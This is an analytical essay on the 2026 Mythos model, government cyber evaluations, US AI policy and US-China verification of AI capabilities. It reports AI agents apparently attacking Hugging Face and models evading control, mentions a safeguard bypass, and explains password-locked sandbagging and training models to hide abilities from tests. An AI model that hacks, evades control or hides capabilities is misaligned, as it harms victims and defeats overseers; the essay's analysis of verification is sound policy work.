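In a dispute over its Pentagon contract, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The National Security Agency was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies.

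Officials who could not use the model received briefings. On April 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, briefed the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported that in mid-May, Anthropic executives gave the House committee a live demonstration of how Mythos finds and reasons about software flaws.

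A committee aide said the live demonstration had reinforced how urgently federal agencies needed the best American models, so that they could fix flaws before adversaries exploited them. Members also discussed safeguards and how to keep advanced chips from China. The aide's emphasis on access suggests that demonstrating a capability can make witnesses want it for themselves.

### The British test

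The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to Mythos and checked it independently. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

The hardest test that Mythos passed was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

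Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable the model is. The true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. But one success is enough to prove that the model can carry out the whole attack, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5,

or about 83 percent. On a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders. The simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

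In April, Mythos failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The institute warned that this did not necessarily mean Mythos was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to them. A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

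### Whether Anthropic was exaggerating

*White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. Customers are drawn to a product they believe is uniquely powerful, and withholding it can add to its appeal. Trump officials had long suspected another motive. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had accused people warning about AI of using fear to gain control of regulation, and Vice President JD Vance had suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. The White House also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers. Anthropic denied this, but a shortage would have given it a commercial reason to limit access.

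The British test answers much of this objection. The institute had no model to sell, used its own tests and reported where Mythos failed. It does depend on developers for early access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. The American government's behavior is perhaps better evidence. It was fighting Anthropic in court and had good reason to dismiss the company's claims, yet its agencies wanted the model. Sacks himself said that on hacking, Anthropic's warning was "more on the real side".

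These witnesses confirmed only part of what Anthropic had claimed. The institute found that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks and was ahead of other models, but its published tests did not cover the thousands of flaws. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had predicted in April that rivals would catch up within months and said that Mythos was not a "special model", which suggests that he was not trying to advertise it.

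### The administration's change of course

In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order under which the government would vet new models before release. The next day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

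Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 was narrower than the draft, as the title of SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) indicates. Officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

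Trump's AI order allows developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release (*Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The NSA will run classified tests (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, and the order also provides for a clearinghouse on AI cybersecurity (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

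Ten days later the government imposed a mandatory restriction, directing Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this an escalation in the use of export controls.

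A demonstration had apparently prompted the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government's letter gave no details. If Anthropic is right, officials acted on a single bypass without checking whether rival models could do the same. The British institute had avoided this mistake by giving Mythos and its rivals the same tests.

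After two weeks the government let a small group of American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5, and by June 30 it had lifted the controls on both models, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

These measures controlled who could use a model and when, but did not limit what the United States itself could build or use. A mutual limit would depend on talks with China.

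### How much Mythos explains

Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the administration's change of mind to Mythos. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of the June order gives this account some support. It warns of models that can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with minimal human input, which closely matches what Anthropic and the British institute had reported about Mythos.

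But some of the plans may be older than Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two sources on a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. One of the sources said officials had been working on it before Mythos was released. This claim comes from a single anonymous source and concerns a related plan, not the June order itself. Many of the ideas under discussion had also appeared in Biden's order, so officials did not need Mythos to think of them. Most likely, Mythos gave existing ideas enough support for Trump to sign some of them.

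The live demonstration to Congress cannot have started the change, because it took place more than a week after the first reports of the planned order. Several agencies could already try Mythos themselves, which probably persuaded the administration more than any briefing did.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

Incidents could also explain American policy from July onwards. That month OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving its own models. Its August 2026 technical report covers an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had likely carried out the attack.

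Days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the department considered too dangerous, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the means to shut their models down. The bill went far beyond the voluntary reviews in Trump's order. According to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures in August, and lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

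A real incident is harder to dismiss than a demonstration. OpenAI did not choose the occasion, and an attack by its own agents was bad publicity. The victim was also a real company, whereas the British institute had used simulated, undefended networks.

Legislators seldom write a bill in a few days, so Lieu and Moran probably began theirs before the incident and then saw the incident as a good moment to publish it. Earlier demonstrations may have helped to prepare them, much as Eligible Receiver had prepared the Pentagon for the Solar Sunrise intrusions, but the timing is not evidence that they did. The bill would do little about the models that members of Congress had tried in April, because a company cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's laptop.

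## How showing an AI system to a rival state differs from showing a weapon

The officials who tested Mythos or watched it at work in 2026 were American or British. A mutual limit on AI would also need China's agreement. The American and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of AI since 2024, but apparently without examining each other's systems.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese delegation soon turned to export controls, the American rules that keep advanced chips out of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard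 any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Chinese accounts are warmer. Fudan University in Shanghai describes "in-depth discussions" of risk, and a Chinese radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa calls the exchange constructive. But the report also mentions China's complaint about American restrictions, so the two sides agree on at least part of what happened.

The delegations to the 2024 talks were badly matched. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries played a supporting role, and that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations. The Americans also had little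 to show, because no AI system could yet do what Mythos did two years later.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made this policy conditional on the other's, and that the governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested.

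Mythos revived talks between the United States and China about AI. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. Daniel Remler, who had taken part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that month to begin a new dialogue. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, in The Business Times, reported that over the summer Chinese officials worried that the United States could use such models as weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access.

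When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to tell each other about.

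On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There seems to be no public report that they have.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA. The Chinese state news agency's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither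 government has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so there is nothing yet to verify.

### The request in Singapore

None of these accounts describes either government demonstrating an AI system to the other, and there seems to be no public record of any state doing this for a rival, though a confidential demonstration may have gone unreported. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the United Nations Security Council in September, but *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) mentions only speeches. In October, Concordia AI, a safety group from Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters to brief staff there on China's approach, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

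The closest known case is a request that Anthropic refused. In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed company officials at a meeting in Singapore to give Beijing access to the Mythos model. The request was unofficial, but American officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly approved it, according to *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

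Chinese officials argued that they needed such models to find flaws in the software that runs their own infrastructure. Apple and Microsoft had received Mythos for the same kind of work. But former American officials told the newspaper that Washington wanted its intelligence agencies to use the model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. If China repaired those networks, the United States would lose that opportunity.

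The Chinese representative wanted to use Mythos, not just watch it. A supervised demonstration would have given Chinese experts evidence of what the model could do without handing it over. Neither side appears to have proposed one.

### How an AI system differs from a weapon

| | Missile, shell or warhead | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting** | Inspectors can count, measure and tag each item | Inspectors can count the computers but not the copies of the model |
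| **Test results** | A missile's length does not depend on who measures it | Results depend on the testers' prompts, tools and effort |
| **Theft** | Witnesses cannot carry the weapon away | The model fits on storage drives, and its answers can help to train a copy |
| **Staging** | The host needs a convincing dummy | The host needs hidden helpers, a second model or stored answers |
| **Useful life of the evidence** | Often decades | Often months |
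| **Owner** | Usually the state | Usually a company |

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, so a government that deletes a model in front of witnesses may have kept a copy that works just as well. Inspectors also cannot tell what a model is for by looking at the file, much as the visitors to Soviet laboratories could not tell what a fermenter was for. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and fraudulent emails at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say an AI model wrote most of that part of their article.

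A model's success at a task is more informative than a failure because performance depends on elicitation. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much, and better prompts or tools might bring out more. If it fails all ten attempts, its true success rate with the same prompts and tools could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A host could also train a model to fail dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password.

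This makes it very hard to prove that a country lacks a dangerous model. China says it concentrates on applying AI across its economy, while many American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans suspect deception and wonder about "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". China could not dispel this suspicion by showing them a mediocre model.

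A thief may not need the weights, because developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a process called distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. Distillation takes many answers, so a demonstration with a few dozen tasks would give a rival little to train on. The longer access that the Chinese think tank wanted would have been riskier.

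An AI demonstration can also be easy to fake. Text on a screen might come from engineers in the next room, a larger model in another city or a list of answers written the week before. A very fast reply makes it unlikely that engineers are typing the answers, but it does not rule out a larger model or a prepared list.

Evidence from an AI demonstration goes out of date even if the rival state that saw it does nothing, whereas a cyber weapon loses its value mainly when someone fixes the flaw it exploits. La Nación reports that American officials had put the US lead over China at about six months, and that some thought Mythos and OpenAI's latest model had extended it to between nine months and a year. That summer the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a system that reportedly rivaled some of the best American ones. The treaty limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons took sixteen years to enter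 into force, and an AI agreement that named particular models would be out of date long before that much time had passed.

When a private company owns an AI system, more people must consent to a demonstration. The company can refuse to show its model, as Anthropic did in Singapore, and a government can forbid the company to show it, as the United States did when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. One newspaper reported that the bans on both models had ended by June 30, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that the government still restricted the more powerful one, Mythos 5, to approved American users. The company would also suffer much of the harm from disclosing information, as Pfizer feared it would when Russian inspectors came in 1994.

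Chinese companies publish the weights of almost all their models, so American testers can already download and examine them, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with Mythos. Witnesses would therefore learn more from an American demonstration than from a Chinese one, unless Chinese companies were holding back a better model.

### A possible demonstration

Suppose the United States wanted to prove to Chinese experts that one of its models could take over a corporate computer network, without giving them the model. The two sides could do this by combining ordinary security methods.

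1. The witnesses write the tasks at home, for example by building several simulated networks, and bring them on a sealed drive. This rules out prepared answers, provided nobody leaks the tasks.
2. The host loads the model onto a computer, and both sides calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of its file before anyone opens the tasks. They check the fingerprint again at the end. This rules out switching to another model or training this one on the tasks.
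3. The witnesses check that the computer has no cable or radio link to the outside, and the host runs it in a shielded room. This rules out help from hidden people or from a model elsewhere.
4. The two sides fix the number of runs in advance, restart the model from the same state each time and count every run. This prevents the host from reporting only the lucky ones.
5. They give the same tasks and tools to a weaker model that both countries already have. If it fails, the witnesses know that the tasks were not trivial and that the tools were not doing all the work.
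6. A scoring program that both sides have inspected reports only whether each run succeeded, and the host keeps the drives. The witnesses cannot take home the weights or a record of the model's methods.

The last step limits what the witnesses learn, like the modified detector that the American physicists proposed after the *Slava* experiment.

The fingerprint in the second step comes from a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number 256 binary digits long. Changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The chance of an accidental match is about one in 10^77. The witnesses could safely take the fingerprint home, because they could not work out the weights from it. They could also give the host a fingerprint of their own tasks, so that they could later prove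 they had not substituted harder ones.

A fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but not that two models differ in any way that matters. If the host changed one weight out of a trillion, the model would have a new fingerprint but behave almost exactly as before. A cheater could easily make such a change, so inspectors could not enforce a ban on a particular model by searching for its fingerprint.

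The computer itself is harder to trust. If the host supplies it, it might contain a hidden radio or a second model, and if the witnesses supply it, it might secretly copy the weights. One solution is for the host to bring ten identical computers and let the witnesses pick one at random for the test and another to take apart. If the host had doctored five of them, the chance that the test used a doctored machine and the witnesses dismantled a clean one would be

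5/10 × 5/9,

or about 28 percent, and no other number would give the host better odds. If the witnesses dismantled three, the host's best chance would fall to about 13 percent. This assumes that they would recognize tampering when they saw it, which is difficult with chips that contain billions of components.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, as Mythos did on the British institute's simulated corporate network in April 2026. The observed rate is 30 percent, but a model with a rather different true rate could easily produce the same result by luck. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent interval. Its lower limit is the true rate *p* at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

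1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 − 45*p*²(1 − *p*)^8 = 0.025.

The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer successes would be equally unlikely:

(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)^8 + 120*p*³(1 − *p*)^7 = 0.025.

The solutions are about 0.067 and 0.652, so the interval runs from roughly 7 to 65 percent.

Ten runs are therefore too few to apply most limits. If an agreement restricted models that succeeded more than half the time, 3 successes in 10 would not show whether this model exceeded that limit. The newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 runs a month later, which gives an interval of about 26 to 88 percent. The two intervals overlap so much that these runs alone are weak evidence of improvement.

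With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 40 percent. The two sides would need about 320 runs to estimate a rate near 30 percent to within five percentage points. If each run took six hours, one computer would need 80 days to finish them. The witnesses in Nevada and Semipalatinsk stayed about that long to measure one explosion at each site.

This procedure would suit a capability display but not an absence display, because the host could follow every step honestly with its second-best model.

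### Proposals for verifying an agreement

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI focus on chips, because developers need thousands of advanced ones to train a leading model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested having the chips save occasional fingerprints of the model's weights during training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and check that the developer's records accounted for the fingerprints.

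The sample could be fairly small. If 1 percent of the chips on a country's register had taken part in forbidden training, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a

1 − 0.99^300,

or 95 percent, chance of picking at least one of them. Chips missing from the register would escape entirely, so inspectors would also have to follow chips from the factory onwards.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several of these methods, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment. The methods are also meant for work that uses thousands of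 chips, and a finished model can run on far fewer. They might therefore catch a government secretly training a new model but miss a government using a stolen copy.

Dodge and Hochberg think such verification is hopeless. In the part of their article that an AI model largely wrote, they point to a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips. But their own policy of denying China advanced chips through export controls also depends on knowing where the chips go, so smuggling is a problem for both approaches.

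A verification trial could test the monitoring devices before anyone signed a treaty. The two governments could attach the devices to a data center that neither considered sensitive and let each side's engineers try to fool the devices. This would reveal far less than a demonstration of Mythos, and the results would be useful even if the devices failed.

### Objections to shared testing

The exchange Bessent expected in November was more modest than any of this. The two sides would discuss how they test models without necessarily showing any. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that experts compare their tests for hacking, for help with making weapons and for errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They want the governments to exchange information regularly, without either making its safety measures conditional on the other's. A country that learned of a better test could use it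 at home regardless of what its rival did.

Shared testing methods would also make a later demonstration more convincing, because witnesses who had not agreed beforehand on what counts as success could dispute the result. But each country needs an agency that can do the testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without one, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

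Showing an AI system to a rival could encourage the rival to copy it, especially if the rival does not yet know that the system's abilities are possible. A private demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos model would have added little to Beijing's desire for such a model, because Anthropic had already announced its abilities publicly and the Chinese request for access followed within weeks.

Testing methods are sensitive too. A government that knows how its rival tests for a dangerous ability can train a model to hide that ability, and a collection of realistic hacking tasks can help train a model to hack better. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* that China had used the earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. The governments could reduce this risk by sharing how they design and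 score tests while keeping the actual tasks secret, which they would have to do anyway for sealed tasks to be useful.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite the Soviet Union's poor record of complying with treaties. The secret Soviet germ weapons program supports them, but the record is more mixed than they suggest. American officials spent years accusing Moscow of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and they were probably wrong. The danger of cheating is a better argument against a treaty than against an exchange of testing methods, which sets no limit that either side could break. Senior American officials also doubt that they could verify or enforce a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

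The United States would also struggle to present a demonstration of Mythos as an offer of restraint while the National Security Agency was using the model. Chinese witnesses could reasonably take it as a threat. A demonstration of how a model evades its developers' control might be less threatening, because neither government wants models to do that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing was watching runaway incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face "very closely". But Remler thought it would be a "huge leap" to conclude that China wanted a negotiated solution, especially while it believed it was behind.
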